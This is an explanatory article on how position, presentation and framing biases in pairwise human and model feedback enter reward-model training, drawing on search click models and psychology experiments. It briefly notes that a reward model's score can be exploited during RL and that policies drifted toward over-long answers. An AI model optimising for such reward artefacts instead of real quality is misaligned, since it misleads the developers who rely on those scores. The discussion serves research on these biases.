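# Presentation and position biases in pairwise feedback used to train reward models

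## How comparisons become a reward signal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a numerical score for quality. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. They usually build a reward model from pairwise comparisons, in which a person or a language model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The choice depends mostly on the responses themselves, but also partly on how they are presented, including which response comes first, how the question is worded, and what else is in view. These effects of presentation are called position bias and presentation bias.

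The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), an analysis of the annotators' role, describes the steps. Annotators rank outputs, the developer fits a reward model to the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Developers need such a procedure because after its initial training on text, a model mostly reproduces the patterns of that text, including harmful ones. They rely on comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either, and no automatic test exists for the quality of a poem.

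### One comparison, from prompt to stored pair

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more. The other vaguely mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". A developer samples such responses from one or two language models, and an interface shows them side by side or one above the other.

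The next steps vary, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one version in enough detail to apply it to the sky example. Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI first rated each response on several five-point scales. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The researchers deliberately left out zero, which would have meant "equally good", to make annotators look for small differences, though annotators could still declare both responses invalid. Three to five people judged each pair independently.

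Suppose four annotators answer −2, −2, −1 and 2 for the sky pair. The procedure keeps the three answers closest to one another, averages them to about −1.7 and rounds to −2, so Response 1 wins. The researchers dropped tasks where the three closest answers lay more than two points apart (10%) and tasks that averaged to zero (22%). They kept 7,118 pairs.

Other interfaces look quite different. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, shows an early Anthropic research tool with an eight-point scale and room for notes, a ChatGPT screen that put two answers side by side in front of an ordinary user, and the public comparison site Arena, which has a button for ties. Thumbs up and thumbs down buttons, the most common device in products, rate a single response instead of comparing two. Most comparisons still end up in the same form: a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. "Chosen"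 means only that the response was preferred to the one alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

A record of that form doesn't include the order in which the responses were shown. Once the Rayleigh sentence is saved as "chosen", a reader of the file can't tell whether it appeared first or second. Some datasets do keep the original order. HelpSteer2-Preference is one of them, so its creators could count wins by position. But the usual training method ignores the order even when the dataset includes it.

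### From stored pairs to scores

That method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In other words, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. Only the difference matters: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. To fit the scores to data, the developer minimises, over all stored pairs, the average of

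loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Rayleigh sentence 1.2 and the vague one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the Rayleigh sentence is σ(0.8), about 0.69. If the stored label agrees, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the label favors the vague sentence, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each label pushes the gap between the scores toward the sentence it favors, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. That is 0.31 when the label favors the Rayleigh sentence and 0.69 when it favors the vague one. If the Rayleigh sentence wins 69 of a hundred such comparisons, the pushes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap stays at 0.8. The scores therefore settle where they reproduce the observed share of wins, and anything that changes that share changes the scores,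 whether or not it has to do with quality.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that reward modelling is far from the ranking problems for which the Bradley–Terry model was made. Arena ranks chatbots using thousands of comparisons for each one, more than 26,000 on average in the data the paper cites. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared only once, and the model must then score responses that nobody has ever compared. It can do so only by learning which features of the text went with winning. Since nobody sees the same pair again with the positions swapped, it is impossible to tell from a single record whether position decided the choice.

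The reward model's design also hides the slot in which each response appeared. An ordinary reward model is a language model with one extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. It scores each response separately, reading the prompt with only that response, and the training code subtracts one score from the other. As Sun and colleagues observe, exchanging the two responses therefore flips the prediction, so the model cannot favour the first slot. The labels can still carry a bias towards that slot, and a label that reflects position looks the same as one that reflects quality.

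Some newer reward models read both responses together. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle private information, trained one that takes in two responses, writes a short line of reasoning and gives a preference score between −2 and 2. Such a model reads one response before the other, so it can acquire a position bias of its own. So can an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to make comparisons.

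The loss above discards most of the information in graded answers because it treats "much better" and "slightly better" the same. The Llama 2 team tried to keep the difference by subtracting a margin m inside the formula, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing gains.

The last step is to train the policy, the language model whose behaviour the developer wants to change. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's published recipe for turning an open base model into an assistant, has this step as the last of its eight training stages. The team used an openly available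 Bradley–Terry reward model to score the policy's answers to about 76,000 prompts, and collected no new human judgments. During this stage, the policy's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts, judged by a language model, rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. The team put the stage last because its reward is the easiest to exploit, and they warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

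Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses. DPO uses the same stored pairs, so any bias introduced by how the responses were displayed is still in the training data.

### Display, wording and taste

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of the slot it is in. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may favour what they read last, which would be position bias. Or the stronger language models may have landed in the second slot more often, in which case the annotators were simply right. The percentages alone cannot decide between the two. A swap test could: show the same pair again with the responses exchanged, and see whether the preference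 follows the response or stays with the slot. (Search engines have the corresponding problem with clicks, since users click on the top result partly because it is at the top.)

Presentation bias is any effect that the way a response is displayed has on how people judge it. Position bias is one kind, and response speed can cause another. Lambert remarks that since the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. A delay of a few seconds can therefore change how people judge the same text.

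A framing effect occurs when the wording of the question or the instructions changes an annotator's judgment while the responses and their layout stay the same. For example, an annotator comparing two working programs, one terse and one with a comment on every step, may well pick the terse one when asked "Which response is better?" but may pick the other after reading instructions that mention readable comments. This is not necessarily a fault, since developers write instructions to steer judgments. A framing effect does damage mainly when nobody intended the steering, or when the people who later use the labels do not know about it.

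A preference for some property of the response differs from all of these. If annotators like the Rayleigh sentence because it is precise, they will like it in either slot, at any speed and in any typeface. The test is whether changing only the display or the question changes the judgment.

A preference for length is hard to classify as either a taste or an effect of display. Chang and colleagues found that chosen responses were longer on average than rejected ones in all three public preference datasets they measured. The averages were 1,055 tokens (word fragments) for chosen responses and 624 for rejected ones in data from Arena's users, 439 and 373 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and 79 and 73 in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset. Length stays with the text when a response moves to another slot, so by the test above a preference for it is a taste. A longer answer may also contain more of what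 the user needed, or come from a stronger model, and these averages cannot separate such causes. But a long answer also takes up more of the screen and can look thorough to someone who only skims it, which is much closer to an effect of display. The Amazon team leaned towards treating the preference for length as a defect. Their policy's answers had grown longer over earlier training stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, so they lowered the reward for over-long responses.

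Separating length from position also matters in practice, because the reward model can detect a response's length from its text but not the position in which annotators saw it. If longer responses win more often, the model can learn to score length directly, whatever the annotators' motive was.

### Who makes the comparisons

Paid annotators still make many of the comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected some 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. The largest laboratories also pay for this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers on data platforms who help through "preference selection", among other tasks.

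Ordinary users are a second source of comparisons. They vote on side-by-side screens in chat products and on Arena, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on those votes or only uses them to evaluate its models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that the training data for Claude 4 included data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. In that statement, Anthropic does not say how much of this data consisted of comparisons.

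Language models now also supply a large share of the comparisons. GPT-4 replaced human annotators in two well-known public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, as early as 2023. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude itself produces training data based on that document, including "rankings of possible responses". Lambert notes that the balance between human and machine comparisons in the leading models is unknown. A team that downloads a finished reward model, as Amazon's did, inherits the comparisons used to train it and any influence that screens and instructions had on them.

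Very little about those screens is public. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the effect of subtle interface changes is "not well-studied". In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that laboratories normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. The main exception is the HelpSteer datasets, which have published guidelines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but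 most companies scored in both years went down.

Anyone who wants to know how much the display matters has to work largely from open datasets and experiments, where an overall average can hide differences between kinds of comparison. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference in HelpSteer3-Preference is −0.003, almost perfectly balanced between the two slots, and Wang and colleagues conclude that position bias is low. But the code comparisons lean towards the first response (−0.128), while the general, scientific and multilingual ones lean slightly towards the second. These leans are small, and uneven placement of the stronger models could account for them. They cancel in the overall average, but a reward model still learns from the subsets where they remain. It can pick up a slot's influence only through features of the text that tended to appear in that slot. This leaves open when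 an effect of display averages out over many comparisons and when it becomes part of what training rewards.

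## How search research separates attention from preference

Search researchers faced this problem earlier and on a much larger scale. Since the early 2000s, they have tried to train ranking software on users' clicks instead of paying people to label results. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, and there are millions of them. But they depend heavily on where a result appears on the page, so researchers had to separate what users wanted from what they happened to see.

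Suppose a search page lists ten results and a user clicks only the third. The user may never have looked at results four to ten, so the lack of clicks on them does not necessarily mean the user rejected them. *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a missing-data problem. A click is a noisy sign that the user found a result relevant, meaning useful for the query. Researchers call looking at a result "examination" and its probability the "propensity". The search engine logs clicks but not examinations, so its log does not distinguish results the user rejected from results the user never saw.

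*An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (2023) distinguishes several biases in click data. Users can only click on results the search engine shows them (selection bias), and a result's rank affects how many users see it (position bias). Users also click on top results because they expect the engine to have put good ones there (trust bias). Search researchers often use "position bias" only for the effect of rank on attention. In the wider sense of favouring a response because of its position, the term also covers trust bias.

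### Watching people read a results page

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues used an eye tracker to record which search results people looked at. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and got usable recordings from 29 of them. The students wrote their own queries and chose which links to follow. The researchers counted a result as viewed if the student's gaze rested on its title, snippet or address.

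The students looked at the top two results about equally often, and at lower ones much less, but their first click was far more often on the first result than on the second. Before clicking on the top result, they had looked at the second in only 56.8% of cases and at the third in 30.2%. The eye tracker missed some glances (it registered a look at the top result in only 90.6% of these cases), but many of the clicks clearly came from people who had not compared the top two results.

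This pattern has an innocent explanation, which is that Google usually puts the better result first. To test it, the researchers recruited 22 more students and placed a proxy server between them and Google. Some students saw the normal ranking, some saw it with the top two results swapped, and some saw all ten results in reverse order. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges, who saw the results in random order, ranked them by how promising they looked. Adding up the normal and swapped conditions gives these counts for pages where a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results:

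| Judges' verdict on the top two | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First is more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second is more relevant | 15 | 9 |

If order made no difference, the more relevant result would receive the same share of single clicks in either position. It received 34 of 36 when it came first, but only 9 of 24 when it came second. In a fuller analysis of the same experiments, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tested the two conditions separately and found that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.003 in each). They conjecture that the students trusted Google's ordering. The experiment is stronger evidence for the effect of position than for trust as its cause, since a student who settles for the first acceptable result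 would click in much the same way.

Students did respond to quality. When the ranking was reversed, they looked further down the page, and the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But the results they clicked on were also less relevant, averaging 2.45 on the judges' scale, where 1 is the most relevant result, compared with 2.10 in the normal condition. Joachims and colleagues call this quality-of-context bias, meaning that whether a result gets a click depends partly on the quality of the results around it. They also warn that their participants were young, well educated and used to searching, and that all of them used the same engine.

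### Two models of a click

A click model is a probability model of how a user looks through a list and decides what to click. The simplest in wide use is the position-based model. Hager, de Rijke and Zoeter, in *Contrasting Neural Click Models and Pointwise IPS Rankers*, state it as a product:

P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant).

The user looks at the result at rank k with a probability that depends only on k. A user who looks at the result clicks it if it seems relevant. The other results on the page affect neither step.

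In the cascade model, they do. The user starts at the top, clicks on the first result that seems relevant, and leaves. After rejecting a result, the user always moves on to the next. If rᵢ is the probability that the result at rank i seems relevant, then

P(click at rank i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁).

On a page with three results whose relevance is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the cascade model predicts that the user clicks on the first with probability 0.2. The user reaches the second with probability 0.8 and clicks on it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability of a click on the third is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose a position-based model fitted to similar pages has examination probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.4. It predicts the same three click probabilities, so the click rates on this page can't distinguish the two models.

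They part when the engine replaces the weak top result with an excellent one of relevance 0.9 and leaves the other two alone.

| Predicted click probability | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak top result, both models | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Excellent top result, position-based model | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Excellent top result, cascade model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In the cascade model, nine in ten users now leave before reaching rank 2. If real users behave that way, an analyst using the position-based model will divide the click rate of 0.05 at rank 2 by 0.8 and estimate the second result's relevance at about 0.06, when it is still 0.5.

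*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell et al., 2008) tested four hypotheses about the cause of position bias by perturbing a major search engine's rankings and recording how clicks changed. Simple models that assumed attention decays with rank, or that some users click on rank 1 indiscriminately, did not explain the data well. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks.

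*A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives an example from the logs of a commercial search engine. When British users searched for "myspace", www.myspace.com had a click rate of 0.97 if it was listed first and 0.11 if it was listed second. In second place, it usually appeared below uk.myspace.com, the site most of these users wanted. Across all queries, a result lost only about half its clicks when it moved from first place to second. A model with one fixed effect per rank therefore predicted a click rate of only 0.21 for first place, based on the clicks in second place.

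The cascade model allows at most one click per search, but real users often click, come back disappointed and try again. Chapelle and Zhang relaxed this limit by modeling separately whether a result attracts a click and whether it satisfies the user who follows it. In their model, a satisfied user stops, while an unsatisfied one goes on to the next result with a fixed probability, which fitted the data best at 0.9. The model predicted a click probability of 0.95 for www.myspace.com in first place.

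Even this version assumes that people read from top to bottom, and some do not. A former member of Amazon's personalization team says in the blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) that people click on the last result more than one would expect, because they often jump to the bottom of the page. Unlike the cascade model, the position-based model can account for this habit by giving the last rank a higher examination probability. The position-based model also remains in use because it is simple. Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026) point out that its strong assumptions make estimates less noisy but may also make them heavily biased when the assumptions are false.

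### Trust and attractiveness

Both models assume that a user who looks at a result then judges it on its merits. The eye-tracking data contradict this assumption. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but still favoured the first, which attention alone cannot explain.

Trust bias needs an extra term. Suppose users always look at the top result, click on it 95% of the time if it is relevant, and click on it 30% of the time even if it is not, because the engine put it there. For a result that is relevant with probability r, the click rate is 0.95r + 0.30(1 − r), or 0.30 + 0.65r. The general form is

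P(click) = α + β × relevance,

where α and β depend on the rank. The constant α is the rate of clicks that a worthless result collects just by standing in that place, and β measures how much relevance still counts there. In the example a worthless result gets clicks from 30% of users. Dividing by the examination probability, as the position-based model suggests, changes nothing here because that probability is 1. A correction has to subtract α as well.

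Attractiveness bias comes from how a result looks. Users decide whether to click by reading a summary of the page, and an eye-catching summary can make the page seem more relevant than it is. In *Beyond Position Bias*, Yue, Roehrig and Patel (2010) found substantial evidence that more attractive titles drew extra clicks on a commercial search engine. According to *Google on presentation bias in search*, the tests examined how click rates changed when terms in the title and snippet were in bold. The wording of a summary can also attract clicks. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* found that users were more likely to look at and click on captions with alarming medical terms such as "heart attack", whatever their rank.

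Users' trust in a result depends on its slot, so a search engine can spread the effect of that trust evenly by moving results around. Moving results doesn't cancel the advantage of a bold title, because the title stays with its result in every slot. It also isn't always clear that this advantage should be removed, since a caption that mentions heart attacks may well lead to the page a worried user wants to read.

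### When people judge relevance on purpose

Clicks are a by-product of searching, but search companies also employ people to judge results deliberately, which is much closer to what annotators do when they compare two responses. These judgments are more consistent than clicks, but they also depend on the set-up. Joachims and colleagues had judges order the ten results of a single page. When two judges both had a preference between a pair of results, they preferred the same one 89.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 82.5% when judges had to order a larger pool, containing the results of all the queries a student had tried for a question. The researchers suspect that the larger sets and less concise set-up made the task harder.

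Explicit judgments can also measure something different from what clicks measure. When Chapelle and Zhang turned their editors' ratings and click-based estimates into pairwise preferences, the two disagreed on 20% of the pairs. For the query "adobe", most users clicked on the link for Acrobat Reader, although the company's home page seems the most relevant result. For "travel insurance", users preferred well-known insurers to small specialists that matched the query better. Editors judged the page behind the link, whereas users reacted to the summary and to names they recognised. Bias in the clicks does not explain all of this disagreement, because the users who searched for "adobe" presumably knew what they wanted.

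Position affects people's choices even when they are asked to judge quality directly, rather than clicking on results to reach a page. In *Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results* (2009), Bar-Ilan, Keenoy and colleagues showed 65 users pairs of rankings that contained the same search results in different orders, and asked which ordering was better. The users also picked the "best" single result from each ordering. Their choice of best result depended mostly on whether it was near the top, not on what its snippet contained. The site's reputation also had a small effect.

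Other effects depend on what else a judge has seen. Anchoring occurs when an early value pulls later judgments toward it, as when a judge who starts with a very poor document rates the next ones lower than they deserve. A decoy effect occurs when a third option changes the choice between two others, typically because it is clearly worse than one of them and makes that one look better. Eickhoff's *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018) tested anchoring and decoys, among other biases, on crowd workers who judged the relevance of documents. The biases lowered the quality of the labels and of ranking software trained on them. A decoy effect needs at least three options, so it cannot arise within a single comparison of two responses, but it can when annotators rank several responses at once and the developer then splits the ranking into pairs.

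### From clicks to comparisons

Search researchers used pairwise comparisons to make clicks more reliable evidence of preference. Joachims and colleagues reasoned that a user who skips the second result and clicks on the third probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time in the first group of students, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges. However, the rule only produces preferences that contradict the current ranking, and Chapelle and Zhang note that software trained on them tends to learn the reverse of that ranking.

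A second rule, which prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, did even better in that group, with 84.1%. But Joachims and colleagues calculated that a user who blindly clicked the first link every time would score 62.4% by this rule, because Google tends to put better results higher. Comparisons of responses have the same problem. If the stronger model's answers usually appear in the slot annotators favour, careless annotators will agree with experts more often than chance, and position bias will be mistaken for skill when labels are checked against expert opinion.

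*Position bias in features* (2024) notes that users strongly prefer the topmost positions in a list and sometimes the leftmost. Both preferences matter for pairs of responses, which are usually shown one above the other or side by side. Showing two items instead of ten removes most of the effects that rank has on attention in search, such as the drop in views below the edge of the screen, but the bias can still be large. In the eye-tracking study, the top two results are the closest search equivalent to a pair of responses, and position had a large effect there even though both results got about the same attention.

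The counts in the table of single clicks give a rough idea of how large. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry model, let q be the advantage in log-odds of the more relevant result, and let δ be the position offset, the amount that the favoured slot adds. If q is the same size in both cases, then

q + δ = ln(34/2) ≈ 2.83 when the better result is first, and

q − δ = ln(9/15) ≈ −0.51 when it is second.

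Solving the two equations gives δ ≈ 1.67 and q ≈ 1.16. The pages with equally relevant results provide a separate estimate, δ = ln(20/4) ≈ 1.61. Being first multiplied the odds of a click by about five, and being more relevant multiplied them by about three. The two estimates of δ match so closely partly by luck, since there were few clicks, and there is no reason to expect the same value from annotators.

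Trust in the order is one reason to expect a different number from annotators. Google's users had good reason to believe that the first result was the best one. An annotator who sees "Response 1" and "Response 2" has no such reason, unless the interface marks one of them as the default or the annotator has noticed that one slot tends to hold the better model.

Annotators can skip reading a response just as search users skip results, but having to choose changes the effect. A search user can leave without choosing, and the students clicked on neither of the top two results on 109 of 199 pages. An annotator who has read only one response must usually still name a winner, although Arena has a button for ties. Suppose a share d of judgments goes to the first slot regardless of what it holds, while the rest follow the reader's preference. If an attentive reader prefers response A with probability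 p, then A wins with probability d + (1 − d)p in the first slot and (1 − d)p in the second. The first expression has the same form as trust bias, with α = d and β = 1 − d. A comparison with skipped reading therefore resembles trust bias in search more than the position-based model, in which an unseen item gets no click.

An offset and a position-driven share can produce similar results on close pairs but very different results on easy ones. With a position-driven share of d = 0.2, two equally good responses split 60 to 40 in favour of the first slot, and an offset of δ = 0.41 produces the same split. If attentive readers prefer A 95% of the time and A is placed second, A still wins 93% of comparisons with the offset. With the position-driven share it wins only 76%, because readers who skip A cannot notice how much better it is. The eye-tracking counts are too small to show which description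 fits better, even for search.

Annotators also differ from searchers in what they read and why. A searcher judges a short summary and learns only after clicking whether it was misleading. An annotator can see the whole response, so its appearance is less likely to mislead, though it still can when the annotator does not run the code or check the facts. A searcher who chooses badly wastes time, whereas a paid annotator who does so may lose nothing unless somebody checks, and may save time by reading less. However, instructions to read both responses, and the knowledge that others will judge the same pair, encourage more careful reading.

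Long responses can be harder to compare than the short summaries on a search results page. Joachims and colleagues also tried to infer preferences between a result the student clicked and one the student had skipped on an earlier results page, no longer in view. These preferences agreed with the judges 84.5% of the time in the normal condition, but only 54.6% of the time when the ranking was reversed, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample of that size. The researchers suspect that comparing from memory made the choices less reliable. An annotator scrolling through two long responses is in a similar position, because the start of one has left the screen before the other appears.

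The bias may even run in a different direction in pairwise feedback than in search. In the cascade model, earlier results have the advantage because the user stops reading after finding one that is good enough. An annotator who reads both responses to the end may instead favour the one read last. Wang and colleagues offered this as one of two explanations for the lead of Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference. Click models provide little evidence about that case, and only experiments with people comparing responses can settle it.

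## How the order of two responses sways human judges

In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

The researchers found this by accident while trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments. In a larger survey, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also tended to favour the right-most one. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing in case something better comes along.

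Because the items were identical, quality can't explain the result. The participants' denials matter too, since an annotator who writes down a reason for preferring Response 2 may sincerely leave out the fact that it came second. Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that it does not discredit introspection, because people can observe their own process of deciding without knowing what caused it. Even if that is right, asking annotators whether position influenced them is a poor way to find out.

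### First or last

Later experiments found advantages for both the first item and the last. Pacific Standard's *First and Last Competitors Have the Edge* describes one in which people tasted two, three, four or five samples of Riesling and then named their favourite. All the samples were the same wine, though the tasters thought they came from different vineyards. The first sample was chosen more often than chance would predict in sets of every size. The last sample also had an advantage, but only in sets of four or five and among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about wine.

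Real tastings give mixed results. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) analysed records of 136 whisky tastings, each with seven whiskies, and found that people rated the last one highest and voted it their favourite more often. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the expert judges on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking competition, favoured the first dish they tried in blind tastings. So neither expertise nor a long sequence reliably gives the last item an advantage.

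These effects could also occur when two responses appear on a screen together, because people still read them in sequence. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel makes this point about menus in the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*. People read a menu item by item and tend to remember the first and last items better than those in the middle. A pair has no middle, so this difference in memory gives no reason to expect people to favor either response. The wine experiment is more informative because it included sets of two, in which the first sample had the advantage. However, a taster has to compare the second wine with a memory of the first, while a reader can reread either response.

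### Programmers and the top completion

Copilot Arena is a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer pauses, it asks two language models to continue the code and shows both completions, one above the other. The programmer can press Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted each acceptance as a vote for the model that wrote the code. They randomised the order and waited for both completions before showing either, so neither model quality nor speed favoured the top slot.

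The top completion still won by a wide margin. Arena, the comparison site behind the extension, published early results from 833 users and more than 10,000 votes, in which the top completion took 82% of acceptances. In the 2025 paper, which covers 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, it took 86%. The two analyses must have selected or counted votes differently, because the total would have fallen short of 86% even if every vote beyond the early 10,000 had gone to the top completion. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that programmers changed their behaviour.

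If the two completions are equally good, a share of 86% for the top slot corresponds to a position offset of δ = ln(86/14) ≈ 1.8, close to the 1.6 or 1.7 estimated from clicks on Google's top two results. The share of choices driven by position, d, is 0.72, because the top completion is also chosen in half of the remaining 28%. Since the order was random, d is still 0.72 if one completion was often better, but the offset would then be somewhat larger than 1.8.

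Programmers may favor the top completion because Tab, which accepts it, is easier to press than Shift+Tab, which accepts the bottom one. Chi and colleagues checked whether programmers were pressing Tab by reflex. The median time before accepting was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one, and even 6 seconds is too long for a reflex. But a programmer who has read both completions and finds them equally good may still press the easier key. Tab also accepts suggestions in GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant that normally shows one at a time, so many users probably already had the habit of pressing it.

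Another possibility is that programmers stop at the first completion that will do, as users do in the cascade model of search. Suppose they accept the top completion if it is acceptable and read the bottom one only if it isn't. Let c be the probability that one completion is acceptable given that the other is. Because the order is random, the top completion is acceptable as often as the bottom one. For every 100 pairs where the top one is acceptable, and therefore wins, there are about 100 where the bottom one is. In 100c of those the top one is acceptable too and has already won, which leaves the bottom one 100(1 − c) wins. So

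top slot's share of acceptances = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c).

A share of 86% requires c to be about 0.84, which is plausible when two capable models complete the same few lines. Programmers also ignored most of the suggestions they saw, which makes this value more plausible. Copilot Arena served about 390 suggestions for every vote, so the votes may come largely from moments when the next lines were obvious and both models got them right.

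The decision times also fit this explanation, since a programmer who accepts the bottom completion has usually had to read both. Chi and colleagues also measured how similar the two completions were, letter by letter. When programmers chose the bottom completion, they took longer if the two were more alike, as one would expect of people looking for a difference. Similarity had no such effect when they chose the top one, which suggests that many of them were not comparing at all. But people who choose the bottom completion may be more careful readers in general, and the published medians don't separate differences between people from differences between choices.

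Programmers may also expect the top suggestion to be the best. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, use GitHub Copilot while talking through what they were doing. The tool could show up to ten suggestions in a separate pane. The researchers saw participants assume that these were ranked and that the top one had to be closest to what they wanted. One participant described doing "a deep dive on the first one" and checking the others only for parts where the first was wrong. This small study shows that the belief exists but not how common it is. The belief would have been false in Copilot Arena, but users could easily have brought it from other tools.

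Trust and stopping early are hard to tell apart because someone who trusts the top suggestion has less reason to read the next one. Telling half of the users that the order is random would help isolate the effect of trust, and swapping the two keys for half of them would isolate the effect of the keystroke. Chi and colleagues report neither test.

Copilot Arena's design ruled out a repeat of the stockings experiment, because the extension showed only one copy when both models wrote the same code. When one model returned nothing, it showed only the other's completion. Showing lone completions may have inflated the 86%. Chi and colleagues removed identical pairs before they analysed similarity, which suggests that some had got into the data. If accepting a lone completion counted as a vote for the top slot, part of that slot's lead is an artefact.

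### Annotators who rate before they choose

The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference leaned slightly the other way, preferring Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Response 2 won 53% of the decided tasks, an offset of about 0.13. These figures combine the verdicts of several annotators on each task, so they are not directly comparable with single keystrokes in an editor.

Most of this lean in the data of Wang and colleagues comes from close calls, which hints at position bias rather than stronger models. Annotators judged Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point lean. Clear wins, where the verdict was "better" or "much better", were almost even, at 23.1% for Response 2 and 21.7% for Response 1. If stronger models had raised the quality of the second responses across the board, Response 2 should have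 had at least as large a relative lead among the clear wins. This pattern would arise if annotators slightly favoured the response they read last, but also if the models behind the second responses were only better at small things.

The same imbalance appears in the separate helpfulness ratings, which annotators gave before being asked to choose. They rated Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%. Response 2 may have been better more often, but an annotator who has just read a weak first response may also rate the second one generously.

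### Showing the same pair twice

A swap test shows judges the same two answers in both orders, which separates the effect of order from differences in quality. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran one in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* with 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had first passed a short qualification round. The researchers assigned three workers to each question and gave each worker 30 comparisons, consisting of 15 pairs of model answers in both orders. They asked workers to double-click a button to reveal the answer of "System A", then another for "System B", and to choose the more coherent one.

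On average, workers picked the same slot both times in 20% of pairs, counting only the slot, first or second, for which this happened more often. Someone who tossed a coin for every comparison would pick the first slot twice in 25% of pairs and the second slot twice in another 25%. The workers' figure could therefore reflect inconsistency alone, with no position bias.

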